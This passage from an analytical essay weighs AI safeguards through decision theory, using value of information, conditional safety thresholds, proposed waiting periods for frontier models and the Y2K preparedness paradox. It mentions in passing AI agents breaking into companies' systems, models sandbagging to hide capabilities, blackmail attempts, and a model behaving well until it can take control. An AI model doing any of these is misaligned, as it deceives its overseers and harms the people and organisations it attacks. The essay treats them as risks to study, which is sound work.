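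A division of the budget can have little regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. The chosen division leaves a 58% chance of catastrophe in the main case and a 97% chance if safety research is a quarter as productive. If the danger continues at full strength after the period ends, the chance is above 99%. The regret is zero in all three cases because no other fixed division that Gan tested does better within the budget. Measuring regret in percentage points can also make differences look small when catastrophe is nearly certain anyway.

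These results depend on the assumed risks, and the 13 versions vary how well safety works much more than how dangerous AI is without it. One finding is still useful without a trusted *p*. When Gan lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75% to 25% and keeps the proportional effect of safety research the same, the remaining risk falls but the comparison between sources of computing power doesn't change. A regulator with a fixed budget can therefore choose sensibly between ways of spending it without knowing the overall level of danger, though that level matters when deciding how large the budget should be.

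### Policies that suit any level of risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They say suitable policies exist but leave the details to later essays.

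For a safeguard, this means it must pay for itself even if *p* is zero, through benefits other than preventing a collapse. Better isolation of AI agents during tests might meet this requirement, because it also prevents smaller break-ins like those of 2026 and so saves the developer from lawsuits and repair costs.

This is a good reason to adopt a safeguard but a poor reason to reject one. Suppose the $0.2 billion safeguard also prevents $0.15 billion of ordinary damage. It fails the test, because it would lose $0.05 billion if there were no danger of collapse. But it would be worth buying if *p* were above

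0.05 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. To reject it for failing the test, the company would have to be confident that *p* is below that, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument is that nobody can justify such confidence.

One reader of their essay replied that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. A measure that does no harm when there is no danger may barely help when there is a lot. Suppose one safeguard pays for itself but removes only 1% of the risk, while another has a net cost of $0.2 billion and removes half. If *p* is 10%, the first prevents $1 billion of expected loss and the second $50 billion.

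A company that can implement both safeguards should start with the one that pays for itself, since justifying it requires no estimate of *p*. If the two compete for the same engineers or the same months before a release, the company has to judge how likely collapse is, and choosing the safeguard that pays for itself would be a bet that the danger is small.

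## Waiting, testing and conditional safeguards

A company that can't tell whether *p* is above the break-even probability may be able to learn more before it chooses. It can test the model for longer, wait for other people's research, or prepare a safeguard and switch it on only if signs of danger appear. Each option takes time or money, and new evidence is worth gathering only if it could change what the company does.

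### What a test is worth

The value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. Suppose the safeguard in the running example costs $20 billion instead of $0.2 billion. It still halves the chance of a $1,000 billion collapse, so its break-even probability is 4%. The company thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is collapse-prone, meaning it would certainly collapse without the safeguard, and a 99% chance that it would never collapse. The safeguard's expected benefit is $5 billion, so the company shouldn't buy it on this evidence.

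A perfect test would still be valuable. In 99 cases out of 100 it would show that the model is safe, and the company would go without the safeguard, as it had planned. In the remaining case, the company would spend $20 billion to prevent an expected loss of $500 billion, for a net gain of $480 billion. A 1% chance of that gain is worth $4.8 billion, so the company should pay up to that much for the test.

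| Cost of the safeguard | Chance that the model is collapse-prone | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1% | Do not adopt | $4.8 billion |
| $20 billion | 4% | Either | $19.2 billion |
| $20 billion | 10% | Adopt | $18 billion |
| $0.2 billion | 1% | Adopt | $0.198 billion |

The test is worth most at the break-even probability, where the existing evidence favours neither choice. At higher probabilities, the company would buy the safeguard anyway, so a test can only save it the price of a safeguard it doesn't need. If the safeguard costs $0.2 billion, the company should adopt it without testing unless the test is very cheap and quick.

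The value of a test also depends on what the company is uncertain about. Its average *p* is 1% in each of these cases:

- *p* is certainly 1%, because collapse depends on accidents after release that nobody can foresee. A test is worth nothing.
- There is a 10% chance that *p* is 10%, and otherwise it is zero. A perfect test is worth $3 billion.
- There is a 1% chance that *p* is 100%, and otherwise it is zero. A perfect test is worth $4.8 billion.

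A risk-neutral company that has to choose now can treat these cases alike, but one that can test first can't.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose a test catches 80% of collapse-prone models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If a model had a 1% chance of being collapse-prone before the test, an alarm would raise that chance to about 14%. The company would then buy the $20 billion safeguard, and the test would be worth $2.85 billion. If the test wrongly flagged 20% of safe models, an alarm would raise the chance only to 3.9%. The company would still not buy the safeguard, so the test would be worth nothing.

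### Keeping options open

Option value is the extra value of a choice that leaves later choices open. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why it matters when a decision can't be undone, using the development of natural areas as their example. If people preserve a valley this year, they can still build on it next year, but they can't restore it once they have built on it. If they expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has a benefit that a simple comparison of today's expected values leaves out, even if they are risk-neutral.

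A company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose publishing now would earn it $3 billion more than keeping the model on its own servers for a year first. There is again a 1% chance that the model is collapse-prone, and the safeguard costs $20 billion. Suppose also that a year of supervised use would reveal a collapse-prone model before it did serious harm. The option to add the safeguard at that point is worth $4.8 billion. Publishing now would give up that option, because the company can't add a safeguard to copies that other people have downloaded. If the company counts the option's value, waiting is better by $1.8 billion.

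Waiting can do irreversible harm too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If delaying a medical advance by a year led to 1,000 deaths, and each life were valued at $10 million, the loss would be $10 billion, about twice the value of the option in the example. The Arrow–Fisher argument therefore doesn't always favour delay. The company has to compare the irreversible harm from waiting with the irreversible harm from going ahead.

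Competition can also make waiting less valuable. In the standard theory of investment, great uncertainty is a reason to delay a project that can't be undone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this reason can disappear in a race. Suppose a collapse would cost each of two companies $100 billion, and its chance is 10% whichever company releases a model first. Each company then expects to lose $10 billion from collapse whether it releases first or waits and its rival releases, so only the prize for being first affects its choice. Tan concludes that a bigger catastrophe would not deter the companies, and proposes making them liable for harm or having the winner share the prize.

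This result depends on strong assumptions, including that the company in second place gets almost nothing. The danger would no longer cancel out if one company's model were safer than the other's, or if one company's decision to wait persuaded the other to wait.

### Learning over time or from use

How much people learn by waiting depends on where the evidence of harm comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it comes with time, regardless of how many industries have adopted the new technology. In their model, the technology speeds up economic growth but may lead to a disaster, after which some of the industries using it can't go back to the old technology. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. Society should therefore adopt the technology first in the industries where it could do the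 least damage, and speed up adoption once it is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan takes about 40 years to bring the technology to every industry if it raises yearly growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption is slower for the more powerful technology because it could do more damage, and because delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

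Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology. The model has two periods, and wider adoption in the first makes it more likely that any harm comes to light before the second. Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without a chance to learn, society should adopt the technology only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. If people learn from use and can withdraw the technology, full adoption is worth trying up to a chance of about 39%, because society would continue into the second period only if the first went well.

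The answer is more cautious if society can't reverse adoption. At a 24% chance of harm, society should begin with about 53% adoption instead of 100%. At 26%, it should begin with about 47% instead of none, because some use is the only way to find out whether more would be safe. (Gans's 2024 draft misprints two formulas, so these figures come from its underlying expressions for expected value.)

Gans compares adoption in the first period with what it would be if nobody could learn anything. "Optimistic" here means expected benefits exceed expected harm.

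| Source of evidence | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Laboratory work over time | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company can scale a technology up but not back down. The company may know more than the regulator about the danger, and it cares more about the gains, or less about the harm, than society does. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows, and caps the company at that level. The company is free to do anything below the cap, which moves as new evidence arrives.

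Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst case than the cap when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. Their reasoning is that a company keen to expand will hold back only if it has found a good reason, and a more cautious society would agree with that reason. They also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one that a regulator would never later have reason to replace. The proofs don't determine where to set the cap, which still depends on how likely and serious the harm is.

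The models differ mainly on whether evidence of harm comes with time, with use or with both. For AI it seems to come with both. Researchers can study a finished AI model in the laboratory for months, but Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of the break-ins its models later carried out. Acemoglu and Lensman say they separated learning from adoption mostly for simplicity, and that early adoption may help people learn.

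Gans's argument for faster adoption is weaker for collapse than for the harms the paper mainly discusses, such as job losses and misinformation, because learning from use helps only if the first failure is small enough to recover from. A limited release is a reasonable compromise, and Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments for this reason. But a small release would not reveal a danger that appears only when millions of people, or thousands of cooperating agents, use a model at once.

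### Safeguards with a threshold

A conditional safeguard is one that a developer prepares now and switches on when a measurement crosses a threshold. Suppose preparing the $20 billion safeguard costs $1 billion, and switching it on costs the other $19 billion. Let *w* be the chance that, if the model is collapse-prone, the company finds out and gets the safeguard working in time. If the chance of a collapse-prone model is 1% and there are no false alarms, the expected net benefit in billions of dollars is

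0.01 × *w* × (500 − 19) − 1

This is positive if *w* is above about 21%. Buying the whole safeguard at once would lose $15 billion on average, so even an unreliable warning makes the conditional version the better choice.

If the chance of a collapse-prone model is 10%, buying the whole safeguard at once has an expected net benefit of $30 billion. The conditional version does better only if *w* is above about 64%. The more likely the danger, the more reliable the warning has to be to justify waiting for it.

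Many AI companies have published policies built on this idea. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recommend pairs of thresholds, so that if a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level. The measure of danger could be a model's score on a test of whether it can help with biological weapons. A company that can't provide the required protection should pause development or release until it can.

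The policies fell well short of this standard. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. A company that matched the best of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. The scores cover written promises in 2025, which may differ from what the companies do and from later policies.

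### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposes putting limits of this kind into law. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but wants companies to slow down enough to develop it safely. Under one proposal, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

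The wait applies only after a large increase in capability. Amodei also favours checkpoints, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing the model further or releasing it.

Anthropic is trying out a wait of only 14 days. The company also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Waiting can therefore reduce the danger as well as provide information about it.

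Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait far too short. If AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, six such waits would delay that by at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

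The value of waiting also depends on whether a company or regulator would act on a problem that researchers find. If neither would, even an accurate test has no value as information. Amodei wants the authorities to be able to block dangerous models, so a bad result could change what a company does. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports required tests and audits but doubts that they would have real consequences. He also sees no explanation of why Anthropic would recognise that it could no longer build AI safely.

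### How a conditional safeguard can fail

*w* is high only if signs of danger are likely to appear before the collapse, the tests are likely to detect them, the company is likely to respect its threshold, and the safeguard is likely to be ready in time. If each of these is 80% likely, given the ones before it, *w* is about 41%. In the example, that is high enough to justify the conditional safeguard when the chance of a collapse-prone model is 1%, but too low to justify waiting when that chance is 10%.

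A dangerous ability can appear suddenly between tests. The Straits Times reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so a company that tests every three months may now miss nearly twice as much progress between tests. Stelling and colleagues recommend setting thresholds well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. This gives the company more time but also causes more false alarms, each of which would cost $19 billion in the example.

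Even if the signs exist, tests may miss them, and a long run of clean results can't rule out a rare failure. A capable model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed focus on known dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and score close to zero on looking for new ones.

A company may also loosen a threshold when keeping it becomes expensive. The pressure to do so is greatest just after a model crosses the threshold, because the company may have to hold back a valuable product. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards without any company breaking its own policy. An outside regulator would have less to lose from enforcing the threshold.

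Finally, some safeguards are hard or impossible to add late. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter after release if it has already built one. Most of the policies promise only to develop protections, and developing them may take longer than the warning allows. A company has to apply REX, the method that deletes hazardous experts, before it publishes the weights. Training on documents about well-behaved AI keeps most of its benefit if it starts near the end of pretraining. Adding it after pretraining would mean repeating part of pretraining, so a company has to choose this safeguard before it can test the finished model.

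## The preparedness paradox: judging a safeguard after nothing went wrong

Suppose a company releases a model with a safeguard, and five years pass without a collapse. The company must then decide whether to keep paying for the safeguard. Those five years don't settle the question, because they could look the same whether or not anyone needed the safeguard.

### The paradox and two similar ideas

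The preparedness paradox is the mistake of concluding that a danger was never serious because preparation kept the harm small. For example, people stopped talking about acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer largely because governments restricted the pollution that caused them. In 2022, the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that neither had ever been anything to worry about, since people no longer talked about them.

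During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people called this mistake the "prevention paradox", a term that already had a different meaning. In 1981 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. For instance, most babies with Down's syndrome are born to younger mothers, even though an older mother is more likely to have a baby with the condition. Rose's paradox is about who gets a disease and doesn't depend on anyone misjudging the past.

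A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast that turns out false because people act on it. Suppose epidemiologists predict 100,000 deaths, the government closes schools in response, and the closures keep deaths to 5,000. The preparedness paradox occurs only if people then conclude that the disease was never dangerous. Forecasters can make this less likely by saying from the start that 100,000 people will die if nobody acts.

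### The millennium bug

The best-known dispute of this kind is about the millennium bug, or Y2K. For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, which meant that many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, puts the worldwide cost of checks and repairs at $300 billion to $500 billion, though the evidence for this estimate is thin. When 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people called the danger a hoax. According to the National Academies, Y2K's reputation as a hoax discouraged thorough study of what had happened.

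Tests run before 2000 are good evidence that some of the danger was real, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch what it did. When a Swedish nuclear plant tried this in 1998, its computers shut down the reactor because they couldn't recognise the date. Chrysler tested a whole car factory this way in 1997, and the security system let nobody in or out and the clocks that recorded workers' hours stopped working. The British Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing.

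Repairs missed some Y2K faults. A computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. A faulty repair also left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

The economist John Quiggin had doubted the danger before 2000 and still thought afterwards that most of the money was wasted. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) points out that Italy started late and did much less than the English-speaking countries, and that many small businesses and schools did little or nothing. Few of them had noticeable problems. He thinks most organisations could have waited and repaired faults as they appeared.

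Other evidence suggests that people overestimated the number of dangerous faults. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three. According to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, forecasters initially expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail. Tests in late 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%.

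The computer scientist Ross Anderson reached a similar conclusion three weeks before the date. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) describes a survey of Cambridge University's hundred or more departments, colleges and institutes, which treat patients, run particle accelerators and house students. None of the faults found would have seriously affected the university's work, even if everyone had ignored them until January. But manufacturers had already supplied fixes for the most expensive equipment, so even a department that did nothing could benefit from those fixes.

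### What Italy's experience can show

The same problem affects the comparison with Italy. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports that when Italy's Y2K coordinator finally began checking with important utilities, they answered, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had probably been working with their Italian suppliers without telling the government.

Countries that started late also paid less, because early starters had learned which equipment needed no repair. For example, early starters tested lifts for about a year before finding that they didn't have a problem, according to the American Y2K coordinator John Koskinen in an interview with the Co-Intelligence Institute. Automated tools cut the cost of repairing business software from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents. Italy did make repairs. In 1999 it spent about $97 per telephone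 line, compared with $195 in the United States. The number of telephone lines is a rough measure of how much technology a country had.

Reports of failures are also incomplete. The Senate Special Committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, even though reliable news services had described incidents there.

Quiggin replies that if late starters could rely on other countries' work, Australia should have done so too. This is a fair criticism of Australia's spending, but if every country had waited, nobody would have developed the tools or worked out which machines to ignore. Italy's experience is evidence of how a country could fare by starting late while others were making repairs, but not of what would have happened if nobody had made any.

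Comparing AI companies could mislead in the same way. A company that releases a model without a misuse filter might see no attacks because a rival's monitoring had already led the police to the likely attackers. The company's own filter would have added little in that case, but this would not show that filters in general were unnecessary.

The evidence supports repairing critical systems but casts doubt on much of the remaining work. The two sides disagree about this less than it first appears. Quiggin accepts a "vigorous remediation effort" for the most important systems, and Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K services, accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell their products.

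### How much quiet years reveal

A calculation illustrates how weak the evidence from a quiet period can be. Suppose two views of a model are equally likely at first. On the high-risk view, the model has a 20% chance of collapse each year without its safeguard and a 2% chance with it. On the low-risk view, the chance is 0.1% a year either way, so the safeguard does nothing.

Bayes' rule says how far to change these probabilities after five quiet years. Because the two views start out equally likely, the new probability of the high-risk view is the chance it gave to five quiet years, divided by the sum of the chances that both views gave. With the safeguard in place, that is

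0.98⁵ / (0.98⁵ + 0.999⁵) = 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.995) ≈ 48%

| | Chance of five quiet years on the high-risk view | Chance on the low-risk view | Probability of the high-risk view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the safeguard | 90.4% | 99.5% | 48% |
| Without the safeguard | 32.8% | 99.5% | 25% |

Under both views, failures are unlikely while the safeguard is in place, so their absence hardly helps to choose between the views. About 58 failure-free years with the safeguard would provide as much evidence as five failure-free years without it.

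The company's estimate of *p* for the coming year, averaged over the two views, falls only from about 10% to 9.6%. If the safeguard was clearly worth its cost at the start, five years in which nothing went wrong give the company almost no reason to drop it.

Years without a collapse reveal even less about the risk when the safeguard is better. If the safeguard were perfect, quiet would be certain on the high-risk view, and five quiet years would raise that view's probability only from 50% to 50.1%. With the imperfect safeguard, a collapse in the first protected year would be much more informative, raising the probability of the high-risk view from 50% to 95%. People might well conclude that the safeguard was useless, although on the high-risk view it had removed nine-tenths of the danger.

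### Crediting a safeguard that does nothing

The opposite error is to credit a safeguard for every quiet year. In the example, five quiet years raise the probability that the safeguard does nothing from 50% to 52%. If a company announced five years without a collapse as proof that its safeguard worked, it would be citing weak evidence against its own claim.

Years without a failure can be evidence that a safeguard works if people already know that the danger is real. Suppose everyone agrees that the unprotected risk is 20% a year, and the only question is whether the safeguard cuts it to 2% or leaves it unchanged. If the two are equally likely, five years without a failure raise the chance that the safeguard works from 50% to 73%. The company therefore needs separate evidence about *p* before it can learn much about *r* from a good record.

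Organisations can have strong reasons to make this error. Quiggin notes that managers could always attribute an uneventful 1 January to their repairs. An employee who had argued for waiting would have gained little by being right and risked being blamed for any failure. Nobody was likely to sue a company for spending too much on repairs. Safety staff at an AI company might similarly find it hard to recommend removing a safeguard they suspected was useless.

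### When failure leaves nobody to judge

Neglecting a danger can make it look smaller. Grace Kind's *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) imagines two civilisations that face the same risk from asteroids. One looks for asteroids and deflects them, so it regularly sees evidence that the danger exists. The other does nothing and thinks its policy has worked as long as no asteroid hits it, since an impact would leave no survivors to learn that the policy had failed.

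Suppose 1,000 civilisations neglect a 1% yearly risk of extinction. After a century about 366 would remain, all with perfect safety records. Asking the survivors how well neglect works would give a misleading answer. Kind concludes that people should be very sceptical of neglecting extinction risks, because neglect looks more successful than it is to those who practise it.

This could also affect the second row of the table, in which five quiet years without protection lower the probability of the high-risk view from 50% to 25%. Philosophers disagree about whether people can treat their own survival as ordinary evidence. If they can't, and a collapse would have killed everyone, the probability stays at 50%. Most AI failures would leave people alive to study them, so this problem mainly concerns extinction. A milder version could affect companies. If a disaster bankrupts the careless companies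 it strikes, only those it missed will still be around to give advice.

### Voters and near misses

Even where everyone survives, people may not reward preparation. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results across American counties from 1988 to 2004. When disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

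This was true even though preparedness was useful. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage in a single election cycle and $15 in the long run. Both figures are uncertain, and the margin of error for the first runs from about $1.60 to $13. They are also averages, so an additional project might prevent less damage per dollar. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

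Voters may have failed to reward preparation because they couldn't see the damage it prevented. But they also failed to reward relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris. They rewarded only direct payments to individuals, so they may prefer money they receive themselves. The study is therefore better evidence that politicians have little reason to prepare than that the preparedness paradox is the cause.

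Other research makes voters look less short-sighted. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study that found more interest in preparedness than earlier work had suggested. In a survey for *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People who had lived through a disaster didn't systematically give more to preparedness. In separate experiments, however, telling people how well preparation works and what it costs changed their support for it. Explaining what would happen without a safeguard may therefore persuade people more than experience does.

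Near misses can make people less careful. In experiments by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), people who learned that earlier hurricanes had spared a home by luck were less likely to buy flood insurance. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people took more precautions if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. An AI company that stops a break-in at the last moment could report it as a disaster avoided or as one that almost happened, and the choice may affect what its managers do next.

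### Good decisions and good outcomes

Buying a safeguard can be a good decision even if the safeguard turns out to have been unnecessary. If *p* is 1%, the company in the running example should buy its $0.2 billion safeguard, which is worth $5 billion. But there is a 99% chance that no collapse would have happened anyway, in which case the company will have spent the money on a safeguard it didn't need. A rival that skips the safeguard will probably also avoid a collapse, but that doesn't make its decision a good one.

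A fair judgment of a safeguard depends on whether the evidence available at the time justified choosing it. The Senate Special Committee applied this standard to Y2K and concluded that the spending was justified, because testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had pointed to a serious threat. But the committee had spent nearly two years urging people to act, so it was partly judging its own work.

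Quiggin applies the same standard and disagrees. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, as organisations began processing dates that fell in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so Quiggin argues that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. This evidence is useful, but organisations were making repairs throughout 1999, so it comes partly from systems that had already been fixed.

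The best decision may also have changed over time. Searching for faulty chips was reasonable when experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail, but much less so once tests suggested 0.001%. By then, in late 1999, organisations had already spent most of the money. An AI company should record what it knew when it adopted a safeguard and review the choice when the evidence changes, even if nothing has gone wrong.

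### Recovering the missing comparison

The most direct way to find out whether a safeguard is needed is to remove it in a contained test. Y2K was unusually well suited to such a test. The LessWrong discussion *Y2K* suggests that people responded well because anyone could change a date and see what would happen if they did nothing.

An AI developer can give the same tasks to a model with and without its filter, or train two versions that differ only in one safeguard. These comparisons can show how the safeguard changes behaviour under the tested conditions. But nobody knows which future situation would cause a collapse, so the developer can't recreate it in a test. Testing can also do harm, as it did in 2026 when agents with reduced safeguards broke into real companies' systems. A developer can't safely reproduce, at full scale, a catastrophe that could happen only once.

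Introducing a safeguard in stages gives evidence from real use. The company could switch on a new filter for a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare the two groups for a few months. To have a good chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate, it would need enough conversations to expect about 47 failures in the unprotected group and 24 in the protected one. If one conversation in 100,000 fails without the filter, that means about 4.7 million conversations in each group.

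A large company can study minor failures by comparing users who have a safeguard with users who don't yet have it. This method is useless for studying a collapse, because the company would need to observe dozens of collapses. The groups can also affect each other. If attackers move to the unprotected group, a filter will look more effective than it is. If the filter helps the company ban attackers, it will protect both groups, and the comparison will understate its effect. A safeguard built into training is harder to introduce in stages, since the company would have to run two models.

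Companies can also count the failures that a safeguard blocks. This works for a filter, which records what it blocks, but a count of blocked requests can greatly exaggerate the harm prevented. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests, and reviewers find that 200 came from people trying to make a weapon. If one in 1,000 of those people would have succeeded, the filter prevented 0.2 attacks on average. If one in ten would have succeeded, it prevented 20. The company can measure how many requests were blocked and how many came from people trying to make a weapon, but it has to guess what share of those people would have succeeded.

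The severity of failures matters too. Umpleby reports that, at a conference after the Y2K date change, managers classed 80% of the failures as insignificant and only 4% as causing significant interruptions to service. For many training safeguards there is nothing to count, because a model that no longer attempts blackmail, for example, leaves no record of the attempts it would have made.

Another method is to check the steps by which the failure would happen and the safeguard would stop it. A programmer who finds a calculation that subtracts 99 from 00 knows before the new year that it will go wrong. In AI, researchers can test whether a method like REX has really removed hazardous knowledge by trying to retrain the model to recover it. Such checks can establish that a safeguard blocks a particular route to disaster, even one nobody has taken, but not that there are no other routes. Researchers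 also still can't read a large model's reasons for acting the way a programmer reads code.

Recording predictions beforehand makes all these methods more useful, because it stops people from changing their views of the danger to fit what happened. In July 1998 Anderson gave a 5% chance of serious national disruption in Britain, 15% of smaller but significant disruption, 60% of indirect harm from business failures abroad, and 20% of no measurable damage to the economy. The outcome was closest to the last. But we can't tell from one outcome whether 20% was a good estimate. Anderson also assumed the repairs would continue, so the forecast didn't cover what would have happened without them.

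A more informative forecast would cover events that happen often enough to count. Suppose that, before release, both sides agree on what counts as a near miss. Supporters of the high-risk view predict an average of one every two years even with the safeguard, while supporters of the low-risk view predict one every 50 years. After five years without a collapse or a near miss, the probability of the high-risk view would fall from 50% to about 8%. The absence of a collapse alone would lower it only to 48%. Three near misses in that time would raise it above 99%.

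Near misses can therefore provide much of the information that is lost when a safeguard works. The calculation depends on correctly estimating how many near misses to expect if the risk is high. If a collapse could come without warning, for example from a model that behaves well until it can take control, we would expect no near misses even if the risk were high, so their absence would not be a reason to remove the safeguard.
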